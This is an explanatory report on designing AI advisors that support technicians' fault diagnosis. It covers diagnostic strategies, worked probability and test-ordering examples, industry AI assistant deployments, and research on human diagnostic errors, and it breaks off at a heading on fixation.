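# Designing AI advisors that support rather than mislead human fault diagnosis

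## What fault diagnosis involves and what an AI advisor does

Fault diagnosis means finding out why a machine has stopped working as it should. Car mechanics, factory electricians, aircraft engineers and chemical plant operators all do it. They have long relied on manuals, instruments, colleagues and memory. In the past few years, equipment makers have added AI assistants that take a description of the problem in ordinary language and suggest likely causes, tests or repairs.

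Such an assistant is an *advisor* because it makes suggestions, while a person decides and acts. That person may be a technician, who works on the equipment by hand, or an operator, who runs a process from a control room. A suggestion can help or harm the repair only if someone acts on it. People reject good advice and follow bad advice often enough that the quality of the suggestions alone doesn't determine how well the repair goes, which makes an advisor hard to judge.

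### Faults, symptoms and tests

A *fault* is what is broken, and a *symptom* is an effect of the fault that somebody can observe. When a machine stops with an over-temperature alarm, the alarm is a symptom. Several faults could produce it, such as a clogged filter in the cooling circuit, a worn pump, or a failed temperature sensor on a machine that isn't hot. Each of these is a *candidate cause*, meaning a fault that, if present, would explain the observations so far.

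A *test* is anything a person does to tell the candidates apart, such as reading a gauge, pointing an infrared thermometer at the casing, or swapping a suspect part for one known to work. A *repair* removes the fault. Clearing the alarm and restarting the machine is not a repair, even if the symptom doesn't return for an hour.

Sales literature tends to conflate diagnosis with two related tasks, detection and prognosis. *Detection* is establishing that something is wrong, and a single temperature limit may be enough for that. *Prognosis* is forecasting a failure, such as estimating that a bearing probably has three weeks left. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. A program can detect abnormal vibration very reliably without indicating which part is vibrating or why.

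How far a diagnosis has to go depends on its purpose. Rasmussen (1991), in *Diagnostic reasoning in action*, made this point about process control, maintenance and medicine, separating diagnosis whose ultimate aim is explanation from diagnosis aimed at compensation, repair or punishment. In the case of the overheating machine, an operator who has to keep a process safe may need to know only that cooling is failing, because reducing the load compensates for a bad filter and a bad pump alike. The technician has to know which of the two to replace. An engineer writing up the incident will want to know why the filter clogged, and a manager looking for someone to blame will keep tracing causes until they reach a person. "The filter is clogged" can therefore be a complete answer for one of these people and useless to another, so an advisor needs some idea of who is asking.

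### Why hands-on diagnosis is different

Unlike the clues in a textbook puzzle, evidence from a real machine takes time and effort to gather. Checking a gauge takes seconds, but inspecting a gear may mean draining the oil and removing a housing while the production line stands still. Some tests are also dangerous, such as measuring inside a live electrical cabinet or opening a circuit full of hot fluid under pressure. An advisor that lists six sensible checks without considering the time, lost production and danger involved leaves the technician to work out which to do first.

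Tests and repairs can also change the machine. Unplugging a connector and pushing it back in may scrape its contacts clean, so that an intermittent fault disappears before anyone has found it, then returns later. Opening a hydraulic line can let in air or dirt and cause a second fault. A technician who replaces two parts at once may get the machine running but won't know which part was bad. What people have already tried is therefore part of the evidence. After a filter change, for example, the machine is no longer in quite the same state as when it raised the alarm.

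The advisor often has only what the technician types, while the technician can smell burnt insulation, feel a housing shake, and remember that a contractor worked on the pump last Tuesday. If the message reads "pump OK", the technician may have measured the flow or just heard the pump making a noise, and the advisor cannot tell which from those words. Even an advisor that reasons flawlessly can therefore go wrong when the technician reports more than the observation supports.

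### Alarms, charts, automatic control and advisors

Industrial equipment had many kinds of automatic help before language models, and an AI advisor differs from each of them in a way that affects how it can fail.

An alarm signals that a measurement has crossed a limit, but people still have to find the cause. A fixed troubleshooting chart helps them find it through a tree of questions that an engineer wrote in advance ("Is the coolant level low? If yes, go to step 4"). Everybody who gives the same answers reaches the same conclusion, and someone can check the whole chart before it is printed. But a chart doesn't cover faults its writer didn't foresee, and it can't take account of one-off events such as a contractor's visit on Tuesday.

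An automatic controller can shut a machine down at 95 degrees without a person making the decision. An AI advisor takes no such action. It can respond to a free description of a particular case, including odd details that no chart covers, but nobody has checked its answer beforehand, so the technician at the machine must check it.

### What a current assistant consists of

The part technicians talk to is a *large language model*, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. Its makers have then trained it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its training text will have covered pumps in general and possibly this make of pump, but not what happened to this pump last week. A language model can word a guess as smoothly as a fact, so smooth wording is little evidence that an answer is correct.

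Equipment makers mostly deal with this by adding *retrieval*. Before the language model answers, a program searches a chosen collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. The choice of collection matters a lot. The small-engine maker Briggs & Stratton built a dealer tool that draws its answers from internal documents rather than general internet sources, according to OPE+'s *Briggs & Stratton introduces AI support tool for dealers*. The agricultural and construction equipment maker CNH has an assistant that can troubleshoot from a machine's serial number, as Equipment Finance News' *CNH launches AI tool to enhance dealer support* reports. The serial number is useful because manufacturers change parts in the middle of a production run, and a procedure for last year's version may be wrong for this year's.

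John Deere's *Search Resolutions* describes how to use the company's AI assistant. The user opens it from a service ticket and enters the machine model and a technical question. The assistant then searches the machine manuals and a store of recorded solutions. If the user finds the results sufficient, they can add the AI-generated resolution to the ticket with one click. Only the user judges the results, and they may do so before anyone has touched the machine, when they can judge only whether the answer looks right.

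*Sensor data* gives the advisor information beyond the technician's description. Much of it consists of fault codes, which a machine's controller stores when a reading goes out of range, and telemetry, the stream of readings that a connected machine sends while it works. A vendor's announcement in ManufacturingTomorrow (2026) describes an assistant that turns fault codes and live telemetry into a ranked list of likely root causes, "so technicians start with the right hypothesis". The announcement is promotional, and the vendor assumes that the top-ranked cause is right, which is the claim that most needs evidence. If that cause is wrong, technicians start with a wrong hypothesis backed by a computer's ranking.

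A fault code can be mistaken for a diagnosis. The sample questions in Caterpillar's *The Cat® AI Assistant™* include a request for a step-by-step guide to fix a "low oil pressure fault code". Despite its name, this code is a symptom. The oil may be low, the oil pump may be worn, or the pressure sensor may be giving a false reading, and each cause requires different steps. A good answer would therefore begin with how to find the cause. The assistant has a guest mode for general information and a logged-in mode with the user's own fleet data and machine history, so it could receive the same question with or without the machine's history.

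The remaining component is the *specialist model*, a program trained for one diagnostic task. A typical one learns from vibration recordings that people have labelled, and classifies a bearing as healthy, damaged on the inner ring, damaged on the outer ring, and so on. It may do this very well, but it can't identify faults outside its categories, and it will probably classify a loose mounting bolt as some kind of bearing damage. When an assistant combines the components, the language model can put the specialist model's output into a sentence. The technician may then read a paragraph that presents a measured result, a line from the manual and the language model's own guess in the same tone. A large part of designing an advisor well is making sure the technician can tell these apart.

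### Two deployments of 2026

Bobcat makes compact construction equipment such as loaders and excavators, and independent dealers do much of the servicing. At the CES technology show in January 2026, Bobcat announced Service.AI, a support platform meant to give dealers and their technicians repair manuals, warranty details, "real-time diagnostic guidance" and access to the company's archive of past cases. The same project seems to have reached the market within the year as the Bobcat Service Assistant. Bobcat has launched the assistant across its North American dealer network to help technicians diagnose faults and find past repair data faster, according to The Construction Index's *Bobcat rolls out AI troubleshooting tool* (2026).

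The archive of old cases records the faults that occurred and what the technician did about them, while a manual describes the faults that engineers expected. The archive is only as good as the technicians' notes.

The trade magazine article *From CES to 600 Techs a Day* (Raczon, 2026) presents Bobcat's assistant as already benefiting technicians and their customers through "answers and speed". The figure of 600 technicians a day is Bobcat's own and measures use. It suggests that people find the tool worth using, but it doesn't measure correct diagnosis, because technicians could consult an advisor daily for part numbers and torque settings without ever relying on it to find a fault. CNH's figure is of the same type. The company says its assistant benefits more than 1,700 dealer employees in 300 dealer groups, and Equipment Finance News describes that tool, too, as a way to get quick access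 to technical documentation.

Rockwell Automation, a maker of factory control equipment, uses an AI assistant at its own plant in Singapore. Before it was introduced, Mangleswaran Mahalingam, an engineering assistant at the site, had to search hundreds of pages of a manual for an error code and the recommended fix to restart a stalled machine (Lim, 2026, *Rockwell Automation pairs AI with decades of shop floor know-how*). The AI assistant draws on those manuals, data from the plant's manufacturing software, and the expert knowledge of the people who work there. It is one of many AI systems at the site, which range from long-established machine learning to newer "agentic" systems (language models that carry out a series of steps with other software) (IndustryWeek, 2026, *Rockwell’s Singapore Lighthouse Plant Heavily Leverages AI*).

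The first benefit in Rockwell's story is that workers solve glitches faster. This is again the company's own account, on the website of Microsoft, which sells AI services to manufacturers. Finding the page for an error code in ten seconds instead of twenty minutes saves the same amount of time whether or not the recommended fix is right for that machine on that day. A quick fix that fails may even look good in the figures, if the record closes when the machine restarts and the second stoppage counts as a new event.

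Rockwell can probably find out about misdiagnoses more easily than Bobcat can. Rockwell's technicians look after the same machines every day, so those who misdiagnose a fault tend to see it again. A Bobcat dealer's technician repairs a customer's loader and sends it away. If it breaks down again, the customer may go to another dealer or put up with the problem until the season ends.

### The overheating machine in numbers

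The machine with the over-temperature alarm is a convenient case to calculate with, once it has some figures. They are invented, and tidier than any real machine's. Before anyone has tested anything, the chances are 40% that the temperature sensor has failed, 30% that the filter is clogged, 20% that the pump is worn and 10% that the cause is something else. Exactly one of these is true. (On a real machine a clogged filter might well have worn out the pump.)

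The technician can run two tests. Checking the machine with an infrared thermometer takes a few minutes and gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not the machine is really hot. A flow test costs 100 euros and settles whether the pump is worn. A new pump costs 2,000 euros fitted, and a technician who orders one without testing first runs an 80% risk of still having the fault.

The thermometer helps show whether the sensor has failed. If it has, the machine is at its normal temperature; we assume the machine is hot under all the other causes. A normal reading therefore means either that the sensor has failed and the thermometer is right, with probability 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38, or that the machine is hot and the thermometer is wrong, with probability 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. Given a normal reading, the probability that the sensor is at fault is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.03), or about 93%. The same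 calculation gives the rest of the table, rounded to whole percentages.

| Cause | Before any test | After a normal reading | After a hot reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed temperature sensor | 40% | 93% | 3% |
| Clogged filter | 30% | 4% | 48% |
| Worn pump | 20% | 2% | 32% |
| Something else | 10% | 1% | 16% |

A few minutes' work with a thermometer nearly settles whether the sensor is at fault. It doesn't help distinguish between the filter and the pump, because the odds between them stay at three to two whatever the reading. A hot reading also raises the probability that the fault is something other than these three from 10% to 16%.

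## How skilled people search for a fault

After a thermometer reading shows that the machine is overheating, the technician still has to find out whether the filter, the pump or something else is at fault. Three technicians might each search competently in a different way. One has met this combination of alarm and noise before and goes straight to the pump. Another follows the coolant around the circuit, checking at each point whether the pressure is normal. The third supposes that the filter is clogged, works out what else would then have to be true, and checks for it. These methods draw on different knowledge, so a hint that helps one technician may be useless to the others.

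### Three ways of searching

*Symptomatic search* means matching the pattern of symptoms to faults known from experience or records. An experienced mechanic may recognize the pattern at a glance. Someone with less experience can work through a table of symptoms and causes, as an amateur botanist uses a field guide. The comparison comes from Goodstein (1986), in *Training Diagnostic Skills for Nuclear Power Plants*, the report of a Nordic project on training control-room operators.

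*Topographic search* means tracing good and bad signals through the system to narrow down where the fault lies. The technician needs a written or mental map of the machine and the normal reading for each point on it. If the coolant pressure is normal before the filter and far too low after it, the technician knows to check the filter, even without ever having seen a clogged one. The location of the reading identifies the fault, and the reading itself counts only as good or bad, whereas in symptomatic search, as Goodstein explains, the content of the reading identifies the fault.

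In *hypothesis-and-test*, the technician assumes a particular fault, predicts its effects from an understanding of how the machine works, and compares the prediction with what the machine does. The test is often to swap the suspect part and see whether the machine recovers. The hypothesis typically comes from a topographic search that has stalled or from a vague feeling of having seen something similar.

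Goodstein rates the demands of these strategies as high or low, and rates recognition separately from the use of a symptom table. The ratings are rough judgements rather than measurements.

| | Recognition | Symptom table | Topographic search | Hypothesis-and-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Experience of past faults | Faults that somebody analysed in advance | A map and the normal readings | A detailed understanding of how the system works |
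| Load on short-term memory | Low | High | Low | High |
| Number of observations | Low | Varies | High | Low |

Topographic search requires little memory because the technician has to remember little more than the boundary between the last point found good and the first found bad. In hypothesis-and-test, the technician must keep in mind the assumed fault, its predicted effects, and which of those effects the evidence has already confirmed. An interruption disrupts hypothesis-and-test more than topographic search, where the technician could mark the boundary on the diagram.

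The strategies also fail in different situations. Symptomatic search fails on a new fault because nobody has a matching pattern or, more dangerously, because an old pattern almost matches. Topographic search works better, since it relies on knowledge of normal operation, which the designers can supply before anything has broken. But its map of the system shows only the paths the designers intended. If coolant leaks through a cracked wall into a neighbouring circuit, the technician may trace every pipe on the drawing without finding the leak. Hypothesis-and-test can handle a new fault if somebody thinks of that fault.

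Multiple faults confuse symptomatic search because their effects overlap. If a machine has both a clogged filter and a worn pump, its symptoms may not match the records for either fault. Topographic search is slow but still works, because the searcher will usually find and repair one fault, notice that the machine is still hot, and start again. Someone using hypothesis-and-test may need to consider combinations of faults, and ten candidate causes make 45 possible pairs.

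Intermittent faults make every kind of search harder, probably topographic search most of all. If a loose connector happens to make contact during the test, the reading is good, so the technician rules out the part of the machine that contains the fault and searches the rest. Records can help if they include the circumstances in which the fault appeared, such as "only after an hour's running" or "only in wet weather". A technician who can reproduce those circumstances is more likely to get an informative reading.

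### Repairmen thinking aloud

Much of this vocabulary goes back to a study of electronics repairmen that Jens Rasmussen and A. Jensen published in 1974. They worked at Risø, the Danish nuclear research establishment, and eventually wanted to improve control room displays. They asked technicians to think aloud while repairing instruments and recorded them on tape.

*Man-machine communication in the light of accident record* (Rasmussen, 1969) describes what appears to be the first stage of the work, covering thirty cases. The technicians were known as efficient troubleshooters. The faulty instruments included oscilloscopes and television receivers, whose screens show a good deal about their condition. The researchers chose technicians who knew the particular instrument as users but did not specialise in repairing it, so they could not just rely on having made the same repair many times before.

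The technicians generally used the screen only to decide which subsystem to look at, rather than studying it closely to deduce the fault, as an engineer might have expected. They did this even when they had mentioned aloud a feature that could have narrowed the search much further. Within the subsystem, they tried common causes first, for example by replacing vacuum tubes. Then they checked voltages or waveforms one after another against normal values. They seldom reasoned from the physics of the circuit.

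*Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (Rasmussen, 1976), which draws on a detailed analysis of 40 recordings, reports that the way technicians searched for a fault depended on what it took to get another reading. In the normal workshop, they made a rapid stream of simple judgements, each about a single observation. Where observing was risky or unpleasant, they instead thought carefully about the information they already had and how the instrument worked.

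The technicians' rapid checks made sense even though they threw away most of the information in each reading. Using all of that information is worthwhile only when readings take a long time to get. Suppose a check with a probe takes 15 seconds and a deduction from the screen would make eight checks unnecessary. The deduction saves two minutes, which is less time than many people would need to make it, and it may be wrong. If each check means stopping a production line for 20 minutes, the same deduction saves 160 minutes, so it is worth studying the diagram at length.

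The technicians weren't always making this trade-off, though. The researchers set up some cases with obvious shortcuts, and the technicians still found the faults by their standard methods. Rasmussen attributed this to habit, with each familiar routine leading to the next because that took the least effort. An advisor that pointed out the shortcut could save time, as long as reading the advice took less time than the shortcut saved.

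The evidence for distinct search routines is much better for repairmen at a bench than for operators in a control room. Thinking aloud captures only what people can put into words, and when Rasmussen's group also recorded operators starting up power stations, the operators said little about how they reached their conclusions. They talked about the state of the plant and what came next, and mentioned individual readings in detail mainly when something unfamiliar turned up.

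William Rouse studied this in the laboratory by asking people to find the failed component in networks on a computer screen. In 1980 he and his colleagues published a model that used rules of thumb, in order of priority, to describe how people chose their next test. It agreed with people's choices about 90% of the time. This suggests that a person's search is regular enough for a program to recognise from the sequence of tests, at least on a screen where every connection is visible and heat, dirt or bolts don't hinder testing. The agreement doesn't show that people chose well, because a model can reproduce poor choices as accurately as good ones.

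### Where to test next

A technician searching topographically has to decide where to take the next reading. The best-known rule is the *half-split*, testing at the point that divides the remaining possibilities most evenly. Czeh (1957), in *Studies of Complex Behavior and Their Relation to Trouble Shooting*, a review for the US Army, noted that Miller, Folley and Smith had worked out the technique for parts in series, but that nobody seemed to have compared it experimentally with other techniques. Its theoretical advantage is easy to calculate.

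An example system has eight stages in series, each passing a signal to the next. Exactly one stage is faulty, and all eight are equally likely to be at fault. A technician can test the signal after any stage. If the signal is good, the fault is in a later stage. Otherwise, it is in that stage or an earlier one.

With the half-split, the technician tests after stage 4, which leaves four candidates whatever the result. A second test leaves two and a third leaves one, so the search always takes three tests.

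Someone who starts at the front tests after stage 1, then after stage 2, and so on. A fault in stage 1 takes one test to find, a fault in stage 2 takes two, and so on, up to seven for stage 7. A fault in stage 8 also takes seven, because a good signal after stage 7 leaves only stage 8. The average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7) / 8 = 35 / 8, or about 4.4 tests.

Now suppose each test takes 5 minutes, except the one after stage 4, which takes 60 because the technician has to remove a housing to reach that point. A search that starts at the midpoint then takes 60 + 5 + 5 = 70 minutes, wherever the fault is.

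The technician can do much better by testing after stage 3 and, if the signal is good there, after stage 5. The difficult test is then needed only when the fault is in stage 4 or 5.

| Faulty stage | Points tested, in order | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | after 3, after 1 | 10 |
| 2 or 3 | after 3, after 1, after 2 | 15 |
| 4 or 5 | after 3, after 5, after 4 | 70 |
| 6 | after 3, after 5, after 6 | 15 |
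| 7 or 8 | after 3, after 5, after 6, after 7 | 20 |

The eight cases take 235 minutes in total, an average of about 29. No order of tests has a lower average. The technician makes slightly more tests than with the half-split (3.1 on average instead of 3) but finishes in less than half the time. The best test therefore depends on how long it takes as well as how much it reveals.

The best test also depends on how precise the answer has to be. If stages 4 and 5 are on one circuit board that the technician would replace as a unit, there is no reason to distinguish between them, so the housing can stay on and the average time falls to about 14 minutes. An advisor that didn't know about the board or the housing would recommend the wrong test even if its arithmetic were correct.

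Real machines differ from the example in other ways. Their stages are rarely equally likely to fail, so the point that divides the probability of failure in half may be far from the physical middle. If the last stage accounts for half of all failures, the half-split test is the one just before it. The repairmen who began by replacing vacuum tubes were applying the same idea without calculating the probabilities. Feedback loops are harder to diagnose because a bad signal travels back to the stage where it started, so every point may look bad until the technician finds a safe way to break the loop.

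In *Mental Representation of Circuit Diagrams*, Geiselman, Samet and Wickens (1983) raised a more basic objection. The half-split needs only a list of components, but it isn't obvious what should be on the list or how to organise it, and they thought this was where novices and experts really differed. Unlike in the eight-stage example, a technician in front of a closed cabinet first has to work out how to divide the equipment into stages.

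### What experts know and what training adds

Geiselman and colleagues gave novices and experts circuit diagrams and asked them to correct an error, change what the circuit did, or fill in a missing part. The experts were far more accurate, and recordings of their reasoning showed a more orderly and directed approach. Geiselman and colleagues cite earlier work by Egan and Schwartz, which found that skilled technicians remember a circuit diagram in groups of parts that work together. The technicians' advantage disappeared when the arrangement made no sense, so it didn't come simply from having better memories.

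Both experiments used diagrams, but *Problem Solving in a Natural Task as a Function of Experience* (Lancaster and Kolodner, 1987) used real cars. An instructor at a technical school planted six faults, one at a time, with one problem a week. The experimenter played the customer and described a symptom, and a student mechanic tried to find the cause while thinking aloud. Four of the six cars came with the same complaint, that the engine cranked but would not start, so nobody could have told the faults apart by matching the complaint to a known one. The four causes were a blocked fuel line, a bad connection behind the fuse panel, faulty ground wires at the engine computer and a break in the tachometer circuit.

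A student in the first term diagnosed one of four problems correctly, a student starting the second year got three of six, and one near the end of the course got three of four. There was only one student at each level and they didn't all attempt the same problems, so the scores alone prove very little. How they searched is more informative. The advanced student first chose a subsystem, such as fuel or ignition, and then looked for the faulty component within it. The novice was as likely to start with a single component as with a whole subsystem. The advanced student also considered more possible causes.

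These findings suggest teaching people how the parts of a machine work together and how to search it for faults. In an experiment by Fattu and Mech, which Czeh describes, people looked for faults in a gear-train apparatus and were then split into three groups. The first group read magazines, the second heard a lecture on the components and their connections, and the third heard that lecture plus one on troubleshooting the apparatus. On a second test, the first group had improved least and the third had improved most. Knowledge of the system helped, and the troubleshooting lecture helped further, although the group that heard it also had more instruction in total.

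In their 1985 review of troubleshooting research, Nancy Morris and William Rouse concluded that teaching theory did little by itself to improve troubleshooting, while explicit guidance on how to apply knowledge of the system, or on how to search, did improve performance. For example, a technician can understand exactly how a pump works and still not know whether to test it first.

In *A method for cognitive task analysis*, Schaafstal and Schraagen (1992) separated three levels of knowledge that training in fault diagnosis has to cover. The top level is the overall strategy, which is much the same for cars, circuits and power plants: identify the symptoms, consider possible causes, test them, and only then choose a repair. The next level is local procedures for carrying out each step, and the lowest is knowledge of the particular system, such as normal values and the functions of parts.

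Schaafstal, Schraagen and Marcel van Berlo later turned this analysis into a course in *structured troubleshooting* for technicians in the Dutch navy. It taught the general strategy together with a breakdown of the equipment into functions at several levels of detail. In the evaluation they published in 2000, technicians with the new training solved about twice as many faults as traditionally trained technicians, and took less time. This is the best evidence here that people can learn to search better. The evaluation didn't measure the effects of the strategy and the breakdown separately, but Fattu and Mech's experiment gives some reason to think that both helped.

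The evidence from control rooms is weaker. Goodstein reports that operators in the Nordic project took a course in general diagnostic rules and were very satisfied with having a method for disturbances that their instructions barely covered. Their satisfaction is encouraging, but operators can like a method that doesn't lead to more correct diagnoses.

### What an advisor needs to know about the search

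People change strategy as the evidence and their workload change, and advice that fits one strategy can disrupt another. An advisor therefore seems to need information about what the person has tested and how they are searching. Some steps in this argument are better supported than others.

The evidence that people change strategy is fairly strong. Rasmussen and Jensen's technicians did so when observations became risky. Rasmussen (1974), in *The human data processor as a system component*, says that operators normally have several procedures for the same task and choose between them according to the working conditions, their training and their goals. Goodstein describes the choice as matching a strategy's demands to the resources a person has available. By that reasoning, an operator with six alarms sounding and a colleague on the telephone should avoid strategies that demand a lot of memory.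 This is plausible, but it rests on the ratings in the table above rather than on an experiment that varied workload and counted the changes of strategy.

There is less evidence that ill-fitting advice disrupts a search. Suppose a technician has found good pressure before the filter and bad pressure after it, and is about to open the filter housing. The advisor then reports that failed temperature sensors are the most common cause of this alarm. That may be true of machines in general, but it doesn't help the technician trace the pressure loss, and following it up would interrupt a search that was about to succeed. The opposite mismatch happens when a mechanic recognises a familiar failure but has to answer eleven questions about the coolant circuit before the advisor addresses that failure.

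Goodstein, Pedersen and colleagues (1974), in *The Operator's Diagnosis Task under Abnormal Operating Conditions in Industrial Process Plant*, argued for building support around the operator's own search. They thought automatic diagnosis that tried to be complete would be expensive and often too conservative, while incomplete diagnosis could be misleading or trivial. They preferred to give the operator diagrams with normal values for tracing a fault, and data collected for testing a hypothesis. They also observed that in a control room the cause can often wait until the operator has made the plant safe, so even correct advice about the cause may come at a bad time. They called their proposals speculations and were writing about the computers of 1974. Their objection about expense is now much weaker, but an incomplete diagnosis can still mislead people.

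An advisor needs to know what the person has tested and found, because it can't sensibly rank causes or choose the next test without this information. Knowing how the person is searching matters when they intend to carry on searching, though the case for this is much weaker. The advisor could ask about the person's strategy, but answering takes time and often means taking off a glove to type. It could also infer the strategy from the tests so far. For example, three pressure readings taken in order along a pipe look like topographic search. The success of Rouse's model suggests that such inferences are feasible in simple cases.

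One might object that this is too deferential. If the advisor is good enough, it can work out the best sequence of tests and tell the technician to follow it. Few people would find the 29-minute search above in their heads, but a computer finds it instantly and doesn't lose its place when interrupted. There is also old evidence that people will follow such instructions. Czeh describes a study by Berkshire in which troubleshooters received a "cookbook" of step-by-step procedures, with colour-coded diagrams of the equipment. The procedures worked so well that nobody used the diagrams.

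The objection is right in many cases. When the procedure covers the fault, the tests are safe and the technician is happy to be led, the advisor has little need to know how they would search unaided. Insisting on the technician's own strategy would waste time, particularly with a novice who has little strategy to follow.

But even an advisor that imposes its strategy has to know the test history and how long each step takes on the machine at hand. The 29-minute search is best only because removing a particular housing takes an hour, and the technician is the person most likely to know that. The advisor's procedure may also run out, for example on a fault nobody foresaw, and someone then has to continue from the evidence so far. A technician who has followed instructions for forty minutes without looking at the diagram may have a list of readings but not know where the good part of the machine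 ends and the bad part begins. Berkshire's result, at least as Czeh reports it, does not show how the men would have managed in that situation.

A sensible advisor could therefore take the lead when the technician wants it to, while showing where the readings change from good to bad. For example, it could say, "Pressure is good up to the filter and low after it, so the next check is the filter." The explanation takes a few seconds to read. It shows a technician who is tracing the circuit where the suggestion fits, and it gives one who is only following instructions a place to resume from if the instructions stop working.

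## How human diagnosis goes wrong without a machine

Technicians who search sensibly still sometimes replace good parts. What an advisor could usefully have told them depends on how they went wrong.

Suppose the machine is overheating because an electrician wired its cooling fan to run backwards. The technician changes the filter, and the machine stays hot. At least four different failures of diagnosis could have led to this mistake.

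Suppose a machine overheats because its fan is faulty, but a technician blames the filter and replaces it. Several errors could keep the technician from finding the fault. *Fixation* means keeping to a first diagnosis after evidence against it has arrived. When the machine still overheats, the technician decides that the new filter must be defective and fits another. *Too few candidate causes* means that the real cause is not among those considered. The technician never thinks of the fan, so no reading could make them suspect it. *Poor choice of data* means collecting readings that can't distinguish between the possible causes. The technician suspects the fan but spends the afternoon measuring temperatures that would be high whether the fan or the filter was to blame. *Weak counterfactual reasoning* means not asking whether the symptom would have occurred without the supposed fault. The technician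 finds dirt in the old filter and blames it, although the machine had run cool for months with a filter just as dirty.

When a faulty fan makes a machine overheat, a technician may replace the filter instead, either because they never thought of the fan or because they are fixated on the filter. The two errors look the same to an onlooker but need different corrections. Mentioning the fan may be enough for a technician who hadn't thought of it, but one who is fixated on the filter may have already heard that suggestion and dismissed it.

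### Causes that never come to mind

The best-known experiment on missing causes concerns a car that won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the study, which the three had published in 1978. They showed college students a *fault tree*, a branching diagram of the ways something can fail, with six main branches and a seventh category, "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each. Two other groups saw trees with three of the branches missing. If these groups had noticed what was missing, they would have added its share to "all other problems".

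| Category | Full tree (93 people) | First short tree (29) | Second short tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
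| "All other" if fully adjusted | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

People mostly divided the missing percentages among the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a short tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all.

The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Sixteen of them saw the first short tree and gave "all other problems" 21.5%, but the answers of 13 colleagues who saw the full tree implied that it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics adjusted more than the students did. Mechanics with the full tree gave the missing branches about 38 percentage points, and those with the short tree moved 41% of that into "all other problems", while the students moved only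 16%. With so few mechanics the difference could be chance, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely.

It's less clear why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or trust the diagram to include everything important. If trust is at least partly responsible, a neat list from an advisor could have the same effect.

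In *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task* (1982), Mehle gave people no list of causes to start from. Mechanics from a university motor pool, and undergraduates who said they knew something about cars, read descriptions of malfunctioning cars and thought aloud about the possible causes. The undergraduates came up with an average of 3.43 causes per problem and the mechanics with 3.36, according to *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980). Pooling everyone's answers and discarding the illogical ones left 17.8 causes per problem. Mehle estimated from this that about 21.5 were logically possible, so the average person had thought of roughly one in six.

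They also believed their lists were much more complete than this. Each person estimated the probability that the true cause was on their own list. If all the estimates had been right, the probabilities of the causes on the pooled list would have added up to 5.04, though the total can't exceed 1.

A list of only three causes out of 21 might still cover most real breakdowns, but Mehle couldn't tell how likely the omitted causes were. The same laboratory could measure this in a different task, where people guessed a student's main subject from the courses the student had taken, because university records supplied the true probabilities. An individual's list had a 33.5% chance of including the right subject, and the list of a group of four had a 42.7% chance. That task is only an analogy for repair work, but it suggests that asking three colleagues helps less than one might hope.

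Gettys and colleagues also found that people looked for further hypotheses mostly when new data contradicted the ones they had. A technician whose three hypotheses all fit the symptoms therefore has little to prompt a search for a fourth. People overestimated less when the experimenters asked them to search for more possibilities or showed them examples of what they had left out.

### Readings that cannot settle the question

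Listing the right cause helps little without readings that can single it out. A reading can separate two causes only if they would produce different values. A clogged filter and a worn pump would give the same reading on the infrared thermometer, so its readings couldn't separate them.

Experienced mechanics seem to choose tests fairly well, at least on a familiar kind of engine with a known list of faults. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (Kalagnanam and Henrion, 2013) compared expert mechanics' rules for choosing tests on motorcycle engines with a method that calculates the best sequence from the probability of each fault and the time each test takes. The calculated sequences reduced the expected time to a diagnosis by 14% on average, a useful but modest improvement.

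Choosing data is harder when there is too much or too little of it. Dadashi, Golightly and Sharples (2020), in *Modelling decision-making within rail maintenance control rooms*, interviewed six technicians in three British control rooms about 24 fault episodes and analysed the answers using an existing list of coping strategies. People with too much information may filter out whole categories of it, while those with too little may resort to "frequency gambling", which means going by whatever has happened most often before. These are reasonable ways to save time, but a person who filters out a category of alarms misses any useful information in it.

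A fault can draw attention away from other data. In an experiment published in 1989, Moray and Rotenberg recorded people's eye movements while they ran a simulated process plant. After a fault appeared, people concentrated on that part of the plant and were slow to deal with a second fault elsewhere. Eye movements don't show what people conclude, and finishing one job before starting the next is often sensible. But it goes badly when the second fault is more dangerous, which nobody can know without examining it.

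### Whether it would have happened anyway

A technician can find something wrong with a machine that isn't causing the fault. After a hot thermometer reading, the filter had a 48% chance of being the cause. Suppose the technician then opens the housing and finds the filter dirty, as it would be if it were the cause. If half of all machines with some other fault also have dirty filters, the probability rises only to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.5), or 65%, whereas it rises to 95% if just one in twenty does. The technician therefore needs to know how often filters are dirty when they aren't causing trouble, but has little chance to learn this by opening mostly broken machines.

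The obvious test of a suspected cause, asking whether the failure would have happened without it, fails when either of two faults would have been enough. If a machine has a clogged filter and a worn pump, and either alone would overheat it, then it would have overheated with a clean filter and also with a sound pump, so the test seems to rule out both faults. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of causation that handles such cases by also varying the circumstances, for example by asking whether the filter would have made the difference if the pump had been sound. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies this theory to fault trees, which engineers normally use to work out what could go wrong, so that they can also ask why something has gone wrong. An advisor that removed one fault at a time in its reasoning could rule out both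 real causes.

### Fixation

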